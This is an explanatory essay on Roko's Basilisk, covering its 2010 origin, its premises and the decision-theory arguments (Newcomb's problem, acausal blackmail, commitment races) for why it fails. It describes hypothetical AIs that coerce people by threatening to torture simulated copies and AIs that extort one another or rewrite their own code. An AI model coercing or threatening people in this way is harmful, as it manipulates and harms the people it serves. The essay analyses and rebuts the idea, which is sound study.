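# Roko's Basilisk: does the thought experiment frighten people, and how does it compare with fiction about AI that causes suffering?

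## What Roko's Basilisk says

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence that a user named Roko posted on the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010. He suggested that an enormously powerful and benevolent future AI might still punish people who had known it could exist but had done too little to help create it. People who foresaw the punishment would work harder to create the AI, so it would arrive sooner. Users of the forum generally rejected the idea, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. The argument still spread, and it became known as an idea that endangers anyone who thinks about it.

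LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning and AI, founded in 2009 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone with a few points from other users' votes can publish there, so publication doesn't imply anyone else's endorsement. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded the donation-funded Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It focused on superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and how to make one safe. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and then pursue that. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He soon described the proposal as obsolete, but according to *Roko's basilisk* (2021), an article on RationalWiki, which is critical of LessWrong, people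 were still discussing CEV as a current plan in 2010.

### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko Mijic was a prolific and respected poster, and that summer he was an intern at SIAI. On 22 July he published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about people who think SIAI's work is the most important thing in the world and therefore feel guilty about every hour and dollar they keep for their families. He reported that some donors had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which includes the basilisk. Something like it was already circulating inside the institute.

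Roko had in mind the AI that humanity gets if everything goes right. About 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could save most of them, so each day of delay in building it is a catastrophe by its own standards. It cannot go back in time to speed up its creation, but people in 2010 could think about what it would later do. If they expected it to punish people who gave too little, they would give more. So, Roko wrote, the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. Precommitting means binding oneself in advance to do something that one may have no reason to do when the time comes.

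Many of these donors would be dead by then, so the AI would simulate copies of their minds, first to predict how each person would behave and then to punish the copy for it. LessWrong users already called this kind of threat acausal blackmail. It works only because the victim predicts it, without any message or other causal contact from the blackmailer. The problem is that by the time the AI can make copies, people have either donated or not, and torturing a copy cannot change that.

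Roko expected people who ignored existential risk to enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", and thought the danger was to people already donating to reduce that risk, "say, the least generous half". He argued that a donor who gives more to escape punishment shows that the threat works on her, which makes the AI even more likely to punish people like her. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent might do it if it cared only about the total of good and harm. He wrote that the AI "might" act this way, and he addressed readers who put the chance at only 1 per cent.

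If the AI benefits only from threatening people who would respond to the threat, it has nothing to gain by threatening someone who ignores it. Yudkowsky made this point in his first reply, shortly before he deleted Roko's post, and ignoring the threat remains the standard advice.

Roko proposed his own way out, which explains the title of his post. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can physically happen does happen in some branch of reality. A person could therefore buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. In some branch, a version of that person would win and donate the money, and Roko thought the AI would count this as keeping their side of the bargain. According to RationalWiki, a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, and he answered "sure". Few people who encounter the basilisk today hear about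 the lottery ticket, and the version they hear is much more frightening without it.

### Which side Roko was on

Under the post, a commenter named Gerard objected that threats of torture would be a hopeless way to raise funds and would be more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of SIAI. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He had offered the scenario as a fault in the design of CEV, which he wanted SIAI to replace with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

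*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Rob Bensinger, 2015) focuses on correcting a misreading of Roko's conclusion. According to Bensinger, Roko claimed that if people build a CEV-based AI, it will torture donors who hold back. Roko found this intolerable and concluded that nobody should build that AI. Many retellings start from the same claim but take the AI for granted, so they have him conclude that donors had better pay. Bensinger noted that writers who describe the basilisk as a device for extracting donations never cite a case of anyone using it as one.

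That correction is right, but the post was less tidy than it suggests. The remark about pitchforks comes from the comments, and much of the post describes a scheme for individual donors to escape punishment by pledging their winnings to AI research. It is also unclear why Roko published an idea he thought was dangerous to know. Bensinger, replying to comments on his own article, guessed that Roko wanted an example shocking enough to unsettle readers who were used to dismissing objections to utilitarianism. Another commenter thought the motive was simpler, since a person who expects such an AI to torture him has every reason to warn others against building it.

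Bensinger also pointed out that the complaint about CEV did not depend on blackmail. The argument is that a utilitarian machine will commit atrocities for the greater good, CEV is utilitarian, and therefore CEV is dangerous. The claim that CEV is utilitarian is the weak premise, since under CEV the machine would have to find out what people would want on reflection, and very little moral theory is built in. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI with that goal would not torture anyone for failing to help it.

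The popular version leaves out most of this. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, people must choose between helping to create an all-powerful AI and risking eternal punishment. Business Insider, in a passage that Bensinger quotes, drew the moral that "You better help the robots make the world a better place". A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* takes a job on an AI project for the same reason. Felton's (2025) IFLScience article, *Roko's Basilisk*, quotes the sentence about donors but omits that Roko was objecting to the design. It also attributes to Yudkowsky Roko's report that someone at SIAI had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea, which Yudkowsky had only copied above his reply.

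In the popular version of the basilisk, the AI threatens anyone who has heard of it, and the conclusion is that people should help build it. In Roko's version, the AI threatened donors who gave too little, and Roko wanted SIAI to redesign it. The popular version is easier to answer, because few of the many people threatened could have noticeably sped up the AI's arrival.

Some later writers have tried to repair the argument by changing the AI. The post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concedes that Roko's original entity "seems unlikely to exist" and describes a version without CEV, which simply wants to maximise something that depends on its own existence. This removes the awkward idea of a benevolent AI that tortures people, but it also weakens the case that such an AI is likely. Roko could point to an institute that was trying to design his AI, whereas nobody is trying to design this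 one. The new version also has countless equally imaginable rivals with other demands, and it gains no more than Roko's AI would by punishing people after the fact.

### The premises

People differ on how many assumptions the argument needs. A commenter under Bensinger's article listed three, which were that the AI can torture people even after their deaths, that it is utilitarian, and that it follows a decision theory that considers more than what its acts will cause. Given these, he thought, Roko was right. RationalWiki lists a dozen conditions. The shorter list leaves a good deal unstated, such as the assumption that a human being can predict such a machine at all. Nine premises are enough to make the unstated assumptions explicit.

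1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence, and it will be powerful enough to do as it likes.
2. Its values will be good, along the lines of CEV, and will still allow it to torture some people if enough others benefit.
3. An earlier arrival would save so many lives that the AI would accept a high moral cost to bring it about.
4. The AI will be able to reconstruct particular people who lived before it, accurately enough that the result counts as a copy.
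5. Those people care about what happens to their copies as they care about what happens to themselves.
6. People alive now can foresee the AI's conduct well enough for its later decision to bear on what they do today.
7. When the time comes, the AI will carry out the punishment and not simply let the threat lapse.
8. The threat brings in more help than it drives away.
9. This AI is markedly more likely than other possible AIs that would punish or reward the opposite conduct.

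The argument needs all nine premises. Premise 1 has serious defenders, but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the others. Premise 4 requires information about the dead that mostly no longer exists. Premise 5 depends on a view of personal identity that was common on LessWrong but that people elsewhere need not share. Someone who regards a distant copy as another person may pity it, but has no selfish reason to obey the AI. Premise 6 requires a human to model a mind far beyond human reach, and Yudkowsky, whose theories Roko was borrowing, has said that nobody on Earth has the knowledge to do this. Gerard's mob example is an objection to premise 8, and Roko came close to conceding it in his reply. On premise 9, Yudkowsky observed in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy.

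The argument depends most on premise 7, which relies on unusual ideas about rational choice. Most critics of the argument object to this premise because the AI would have to use resources on a punishment that can no longer change anything, when letting people believe in the threat would have worked just as well.

The list omits many-worlds physics because only the lottery ticket depends on it. It also omits an idea that frightened readers sometimes add themselves, that they might already be the simulated copy, awaiting punishment. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had published an argument along those lines in February 2010, about a boxed-in AI that tries to talk its way out, but Roko did not use it. It would not help his case much, because the copy in this story exists so that the AI can learn how the original responds to threats, and if the copy ignores them, the AI learns that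 threats are useless.

### The name

In European legend, a basilisk is a reptile that kills with its gaze. LessWrong users took the word from science fiction. In David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), a man called Robbo puts an image called a "basilisk" on a wall as an act of terrorism. The image kills anyone who sees it by forcing the brain into thoughts it cannot survive. A LessWrong user, jimrandomh, noted the likeness in a comment on Roko's post. For some months people mostly called the post "the Forbidden Post". According to RationalWiki, another user, cousin_it, first wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and the name became more widely used in late 2012.

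The name "basilisk" is memorable but misleading. Langford's basilisk is an image that kills by acting directly on the nervous system, whether or not the victim believes in it or has even heard of it. Roko's argument, even if every premise is granted, does not harm a reader by itself. A machine that does not exist would have to harm the reader much later, and it would do so only because the reader was the kind of person who responds to such threats. Readers who first meet the idea under the name "basilisk" hear that knowing it is harmful before they hear any reason to think so.

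### What "a real source of dread" can mean

Asking whether the basilisk is a real source of dread could mean asking whether people believe the argument, whether they feel anxious about it, whether knowing about it puts them at risk, or whether they act on it.

Suppose four colleagues read the same magazine summary. Ruth finds every premise convincing, but she doesn't worry about it and gives no money to anyone. Tom thinks the argument is nonsense and can say which premise fails, yet he lies awake at night afraid of it. Helen neither believes it nor worries, but the lottery scheme amuses her, so she buys a ticket and makes the vow. If the argument is unsound, none of these three is in danger. The fourth, Dev, shrugs and forgets the whole thing, but he would still be at risk if the premises were true.

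RationalWiki describes real people like Tom, who suffered serious distress while being fairly sure that the problem was silly. Roko's "sure" is a sign of action, like Helen's ticket, but a weak one, because a single word in a comment thread does not show that he bought anything, let alone that he was afraid at the time.

In Roko's version of the argument, thinking about the risk increases it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* advises anxious readers to pause, because carrying on despite anxiety "risks instantiating its object". This seems to imply that fear itself could help produce the basilisk. But fear makes the basilisk more likely to exist only if it leads people to build such a machine or pay others to build it.

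## Would the AI have any reason to carry out the threat?

The main objection to Roko's argument is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for the past, and for most kinds of agent this objection is enough. People sometimes carry out threats at a loss to deter others. A shopkeeper may spend more on prosecuting a thief than the goods were worth, because other thieves will hear about it. The AI would have nobody to deter in this way, because its threat concerned only its own creation, which nobody can speed up once it has happened. It might want a reputation for ruthlessness with someone else, but it could earn one by carrying out threats it had actually made, and it made none to anyone in 2010.

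Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academic decision theorists, gives a precise version of this objection. An agent that follows CDT compares its options by what each would cause. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it picks the act a with the highest expected value E(V | do(act = a)). The "do" means that the calculation changes the act, recomputes whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. People made their donations before the AI existed, so the agent holds the donations fixed. They are the same whether or not it punishes, and the only remaining difference between the two options is that punishing uses resources.

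Roko wrote that the AI might have precommitted, but a CDT agent would see no point in doing so. CDT agents bind themselves in advance when doing so early enough will cause a benefit. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), two researchers at MIRI, showed in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code will prepare itself for every problem of this sort that begins after the rewriting, but will keep doing badly in those that began before. The basilisk's problem began in 2010, before the AI existed, so a CDT agent would regard the donations as past from its first moment of existence.

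The philosopher Gregory Kavka, who came to such puzzles through his work on nuclear deterrence, described a related one in 1983. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon the person has no reason left to drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person who foresees this cannot form the intention. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form it and would then drink. Roko's AI is in a worse position than Kavka's drinker, because it would need to have the intention before it existed.

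### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoners

Roko was not relying on CDT. LessWrong users were then discussing two rivals to it, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and the updateless decision theory (UDT) of the cryptographer Wei Dai. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out at length a later theory of the same kind, functional decision theory (FDT). People call theories of this kind logical decision theories, and explanations of them usually start with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

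An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted the choice. She put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

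A CDT agent reasons that box B already either contains the money or doesn't. If p is the chance that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the agent takes both. The predictor has usually predicted this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

An FDT agent instead considers what would follow from each possible result of her decision procedure. The predictor made the forecast by modelling that procedure, so the forecast would very probably match the result. Her expected winnings are $990,000 (99 per cent of $1,000,000) if the procedure selects one box and $11,000 if it selects both, so she takes one box. In Pearl's notation, she maximises E(V | do(output = a)) instead of E(V | do(act = a)), where "output" is the result of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or accurately models it.

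This doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although no signal passes between them. They think a CDT agent is mistaken to imagine her own choice changing while the predictor's calculation of it stays the same, just as it would be odd to imagine only one of two working calculators giving a different answer.

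The prisoner's dilemma between copies has the same structure. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A CDT agent treats her twin's choice as fixed and defects, since that earns her an extra $1,000 either way. Her twin does the same, so each receives $1,000. FDT agents know that they will both reason the same way and make the same choice, so they cooperate and each receives $1,000,000.

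Many causal decision theorists accept that people who take both boxes end up poorer, but argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters here because Roko's argument can work only if the future AI rejects causal decision theory.

### Alice and Bob

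Roko applied this kind of reasoning across time. LessWrong users have explained his idea with an agent named Alice and another named Bob, who comes into existence after her. Bob is programmed to treat Alice well if she left him a large sum of money and badly if she did not. Alice has read all of Bob's source code and is certain that someone will one day build him.

If Bob follows CDT, Alice can keep her money, because she can see from his code that once he exists he will regard her choice as past and won't waste resources on rewarding or punishing it. The case is less simple if Bob follows TDT or UDT, because Alice's model of him is so accurate that it is effectively a second copy of his program, like the predictor's model of the agent. Bob's decision procedure therefore determines both whether he punishes her and what she foresaw. Punishing her is then part of a policy that gets him the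 money, even though the punishment comes too late to have any effect.

So an AI of this kind could, in theory, have a reason to carry out a threat against someone who lived before it. But in the story, Alice knows Bob's exact code and is certain that he will exist, and no human being knows either of these things about the basilisk. Its code has not even been written. Roko suggested that the AI would single out people who had thought about his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its code in their heads. But a person could think about the argument for years without getting any closer to simulating the AI.

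The story also assumes that Alice will pay. If Bob can choose his policy based on how Alice would respond, Alice can likewise choose hers based on how Bob would respond.

### Blackmail against a victim who can refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares examine this question in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter.

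A CDT agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because they knew she would reason this way. She would have been better off if she were someone who refuses, and before the letter came she would have paid for a way to commit herself to refusing.

An FDT agent compares the two ways her decision procedure might respond to such a letter. If it leads her to pay, the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer foresees that and doesn't start the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore chooses to refuse, and as a result she never receives the letter.

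Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 demanded, so the FDT agent refuses even when she is holding the letter and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent. At 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the 0.11 per cent figure as 0.011 per cent, which appears to be a slip.) FDT agents therefore do pay in some circumstances, but they refuse when refusing keeps the threats away.

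The break-even rate is the demand divided by the damage, so it falls as the threatened harm grows. An anxious reader may notice that a threat of torture would make it very low. A low rate would favour paying only if mistakes hurt refusers more than payers. That is a fair assumption about a blackmailer whose letter has arrived, but it is just as easy to imagine that an AI nobody has met would punish the people who paid. The next section takes up the separate question of how much a tiny chance of something terrible should influence anyone.

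In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer has a program that does the damage automatically if the victim refuses. She never has to decide whether to do something pointless that would also harm her, and the victim has proof that the threat is real. The AI in Roko's story has neither advantage. If the victim should refuse even this blackmailer, it is hard to see why anyone should give in to the AI.

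Soares and Fallenstein give a harder case, Retro Blackmail, in which the blackmailer relies on something already settled. A wealthy AI trades on the stock market, and a dishonourable but truthful researcher has obtained its original source code. He can release a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each, and he demands $100 million from the AI not to. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

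The AI would clearly do better to rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay, because the researcher could work out from the original code that it would do this, and he would then not use the virus. But a CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher is studying an earlier version of it, and that nothing it does now can change what that version would do. It also reasons that if the virus comes anyway, it will want to be free to pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

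They trace the solution to two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy in advance for every possible observation, whereas a CDT agent chooses an act after observing its situation. This idea alone would be enough if the researcher had stolen the code of the current version. In Retro Blackmail, the agent also needs the second idea, which is to recognise that the version the researcher studies will reason as it does and so reach the same decision about the rewriting. An agent that uses both ideas refuses, and the researcher leaves it alone.

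In both cases the agents who lose money to blackmailers follow CDT, and the agents who escape follow the kind of theory that Roko gave to his AI. He needed such a theory to explain why the AI would carry out its threat, but it also shows how a victim can make the threat worthless. People don't have to understand the theory to benefit, because the AI has no reason to threaten someone who ignores the basilisk, whether she does so on principle or because it sounds silly.

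### What Alice knows and no human being does

Yudkowsky had recommended refusing to give in to such threats in his angry reply to Roko in July 2010. He thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". An acausal trade is a bargain between parties who can only reason about each other, like the cooperation between the twins. He thought people could leave any such trade worth making to a friendly AI, which might also cancel the gains of any machine that used blackmail. He admitted that nobody had yet formally proved that the equilibrium exists.

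In the same reply, Yudkowsky made the remark that has probably worried people most. He told readers in capital letters not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only this could give such a machine a motive to follow through. He immediately added that he doubted whether anyone foolish enough to try knew the sufficient detail, and that he was not sure he knew it himself. Without that qualification, the warning sounds as if a few nights spent worrying about the basilisk might be enough. Sufficient detail here means understanding the other agent as exactly as Alice does, so that her expectations would have been different if its real policy had been different.

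Yudkowsky was clearer in a 2014 statement, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon reproduces in full in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023). The statement starts with the objection that punishment gains the AI nothing. Yudkowsky then concedes that this objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone who thinks that copies of an agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma has already rejected the reasoning behind it. He therefore relies on two further obstacles.

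Even when two agents both want to cooperate and are trying to arrange it, each has to know a great deal about how the other decides. In blackmail, only one side wants the arrangement to work. Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth has this knowledge, including himself and anyone deliberately trying to be blackmailed. Raemon jokes that such ideas are "galaxy-brained" because a mind that ran on the energy of a hundred billion stars might be able to use them. Raemon guesses that modelling an AI well enough to make a specific conditional deal with it would take a brain at least the size of a planet, and adds, "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count."

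The other obstacle is that the AI could get the same benefit by bluffing. It wanted people in 2010 to believe that it would punish them, and punishing them later would use resources without changing what they had believed. Yudkowsky compares this to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gets the best result by defecting against someone who cooperates because they expect cooperation in return. To rule out a bluff, a victim would have to know the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would punish people or only wanted them to think so. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would put in that much effort to give a blackmailer a reason to act. As far as he knew, the basilisk does not work and "nobody has actually been bitten by it".

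He also wrote that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case the ones he had given turned out to have a flaw. He withheld them because of his general views about handling dangerous ideas, which were also why he deleted Roko's post. This made his explanation less reassuring, since a frightened reader may suspect that he was hiding something worse. But he said he was holding back more reasons why the basilisk fails.

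### When binding itself to punish would pay

These objections fit together in a simple inequality. It is an illustration made for this discussion and does not come from the literature. An AI gains by binding itself to punish only if

r × s × G > C

G is the value, by the AI's own standards, of all the help that the threatened people could give. The variable s is the share of that help that the threat adds when people fully expect to be punished. It is negative if the threat drives away more help than it brings in. C is what the AI loses by punishing, which for a benevolent AI includes the suffering of the people it punishes. The variable r measures how closely people's expectations follow what the AI would really do. It is 1 if they expect punishment exactly when the AI would punish, and 0 if they would be just as afraid of an AI that never punishes anyone.

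Multiplying by r accounts for the possibility of bluffing. Only the part of people's fear that depends on the AI's real policy can make up for the disadvantages of having that policy.

Suppose the AI would arrive one day sooner if every threatened donor gave everything. Using Roko's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, G is then 150,000 lives. Suppose also that the threat, if fully believed, adds a tenth of this help. Finally, suppose 1,000 people still hold back and the AI counts punishing each of them as being as bad as ten deaths, so C is 10,000 lives.

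| Situation | r | s | G (lives) | r × s × G | C (lives) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors can read the AI's code, as Alice can | 1 | 0.1 | 150,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Donors have only a very rough idea of the AI | 0.01 | 0.1 | 150,000 | 150 | 10,000 | No |
| Donors' fear has nothing to do with the AI's real policy | 0 | 0.1 | 150,000 | 0 | 10,000 | No |
| Donors can read the code and ignore the threat | 1 | 0 | 150,000 | 0 | 10,000 | No |
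| Donors can read the code and turn against the project | 1 | −0.1 | 150,000 | −15,000 | 10,000 | No |
| Donors have a very rough idea, and a trillion lives are at stake | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | Yes |

With the modest stakes in the first row, the threat is not worth carrying out if r is below two thirds. The actual value of r is probably close to zero, and may be exactly zero, because people become afraid of the basilisk by reading about it in a magazine or watching a video. The magazine would have run the same article, and its readers would have felt the same fear, even if the AI that eventually arrives would never punish anybody.

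A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* doubted that a bluff is always better, and asked why the AI should not reason that torture slightly raises the chance that people will cooperate. Torture would raise that chance only if people's expectations tracked what the AI would actually do, which is what r represents.

Even a rough forecast of whether a superintelligence would carry out the threat would require knowledge of its inner workings, which people lack. Knowing its goal isn't enough, because an AI that punishes and an AI that bluffs have the same goal and benefit from the same fear. A chess player, by contrast, can be sure that a strong program will beat her without foreseeing any of its moves, because she knows its goal is to win.

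The value of s is the part that people control. If they ignore the threat, s is zero, and even a perfect view of the AI's code makes no difference. If the threat disgusts them into withdrawing support or trying to stop the project, s is negative, as Gerard predicted with his pitchfork mob. Some people worry that they would give in, and that this singles them out. But one person's help is a tiny part of G, and if her fear comes from an article about the basilisk, r is no higher for her than for anybody else.

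The last row of the table shows the case that these considerations leave open. A benevolent AI might count every future life that an earlier arrival would save from extinction. With a trillion lives at stake, even a very small r and a modest s produce a benefit far greater than the harm of the punishment, so the threat can't be dismissed merely because some of the numbers are small. But if r or s is zero, the benefit is zero however large G is. An enormous G also magnifies a negative s as much as a positive one. If a policy of torture turned even slightly more people against the AI than it frightened into helping, the same arithmetic implies that the policy would do enormous harm, and an AI that cared about those trillion lives would have strong reason to be known for never torturing anyone.

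### What nobody has proved

The case for refusing blackmail rests on worked examples, not a general theorem. Predicting what an FDT agent will do requires a diagram of which things in the world depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares drew these diagrams by hand for each puzzle. They have no method for deriving them from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, but grant that they cannot yet define fairness formally. Soares and Fallenstein report that there is no fully satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that an algorithm had given a different output.

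The examples also involve a blackmailer who learns her victim's policy and then adapts to it. She could instead commit to carrying out her threat however stubbornly her victims refuse, hoping to make refusal futile. It is then unclear which side should adapt to the other. Nobody has shown in general whether a victim who follows a logical decision theory would hold out against such a blackmailer or give in.

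*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences have a motive to commit themselves early, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. This is because they are both "bullies" and "cowards", ready to threaten anyone who might yield and to yield to anyone who is firmly committed. In the game of Chicken, for instance, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash. In one of the paper's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying very severely, but they differ slightly over which demands count as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

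This complicates the advice to ignore all blackmail, since the parties may disagree about what counts as blackmail. Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents can avoid the problem. Suppose he and another person are dividing $10. He considers $5 each fair, but she demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths, so she would receive slightly less than $5 on average and gain nothing by making the demand, however early she committed to it. With this approach, they would occasionally fail to reach a deal.

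Kokotajlo also wrote that bluffing is impossible between agents who can observe each other's thoughts. That may be true of AIs that can inspect each other's code. But people in 2010 could not inspect a future AI's code, so it could have bluffed them at no risk and saved the resources needed to carry out the threat.

Under UDT, an agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet looked at the evidence. It might therefore choose to punish because people seemed, in advance, likely to give in, and then go through with it even after learning from the historical record that hardly anybody did. But to choose this policy, it would have to assume in advance that people living long before it could tell an AI that would punish from one that was bluffing. A superintelligence with even a basic understanding of people would have no grounds for that assumption.

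### Recent work on threats between AIs

Since 2023, research has mostly shifted from the basilisk to what powerful AIs might do to one another. Andrew Critch (2023) proved some theorems about acausal trade and concluded, in *Acausal normalcy*, that it poses no powerful information hazard to people who think about it clearly and carefully. He argues that stories in which two parties simulate each other have misled people, because short proofs or arguments about what the other party would agree to take much less computation. It is also more efficient to work out what a great many civilisations would all accept than to bargain with one, and Critch expects the answer to include familiar norms, such as not crossing other people's boundaries without their consent.

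Critch's view implies that someone who fixates on a single hostile AI is thinking about the wrong thing, but his mathematics does not prove this. One commenter agreed that literal simulation is mainly a convenient toy model, but doubted that logical proofs should replace it, because searching for them is intractable and the known results hardly extend beyond simple prisoner's dilemmas. The same commenter thought that a widespread norm of decency might not protect humans, who could be too primitive to count. But if humans are too primitive to take part in acausal bargaining, they can't be blackmailed through it either, so this would be a poor reason to fear the basilisk.

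Commitment races have been a harder problem to resolve. In April 2025, the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggested that an artificial superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw but still thought the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

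The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, treats the problem as unsolved in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). In one example, two AIs each build a successor bound to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and by then both demands are fixed. The center is looking for changes to bargaining that leave every party better off, whatever strategy each began with. For instance, an AI might give its successor an extra goal of little importance, so that others threaten that goal instead and do less damage if they carry out the threat.

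A commenter on the agenda suggested that clever agents with a logical decision theory would handle all this easily, because nobody gains by threatening an agent known to refuse. The agenda's author replied that a threatener might have committed to the threat earlier, when it still expected the victim to give in. The author also considered it debatable whether functional decision theory (FDT), as usually defined, always refuses. This is a gap in the theory, and it would matter a great deal if two AIs could read each other's code and make binding commitments.

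This does little to revive the threat to people living now. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion probably fails between humans and AIs, but worried that this reassurance will no longer apply once advanced AI exists. By then the possible victims would include machines that can do what Alice did. People who declined to donate in 2010, or who read about the basilisk today, cannot, and a later AI gains nothing by pretending that they could.

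## Should a tiny chance of terrible punishment worry anyone?

A person can accept that the basilisk almost certainly doesn't work and still be afraid of it, because some chance remains and the punishment would be terrible. This reasoning uses expected value, which one finds by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability and adding the results. A 1 per cent chance of losing £1,000 counts as a loss of £10, so it is worth paying up to £10 to remove it. If the possible loss is large enough, it can seem worth giving up a great deal to avoid even a very small chance of it.

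### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Laiho, a researcher at the University of Turku, locates it in section 233 of the *Pensées*, a collection of Pascal's notes published in 1670. In the usual retelling, if God exists, believers gain eternal happiness and unbelievers suffer forever. If God does not exist, believers have lost only some time and pleasure. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of spending Sunday morning in church instead of on TikTok. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it seems reasonable to live as a believer however unlikely it is that God exists.

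In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler discusses what the basilisk owes to older religious arguments. It clearly resembles Pascal's wager, but Pascal's unbeliever could avoid an infinite loss with fairly little sacrifice, while Roko's donor would have to give up her entire disposable income to avoid a loss that is very large but finite.

Because the loss is finite, its probability matters. Suppose a donor named Nadia would have to give up all her spare money for 40 years, which she counts as 40 "poor years". The punishment is 1,000 years of torture, and she counts each of those years as 100 poor years, for a total of 100,000. Giving is then worth it only if it lowers her chance of punishment by more than 40 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the chance is one in a billion, she would be accepting 40 poor years to avoid an expected loss equal to less than an hour of being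 poor.

But Nadia can easily imagine a longer punishment, which leads to a harder problem. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this arrow notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The number 3^^^^3 is far larger still, but it takes only a few symbols to write. Common formal versions of Occam's razor set a hypothesis's probability by the length of the shortest program that expresses it, so adding a few symbols lowers the probability modestly but increases the number of victims enormously.

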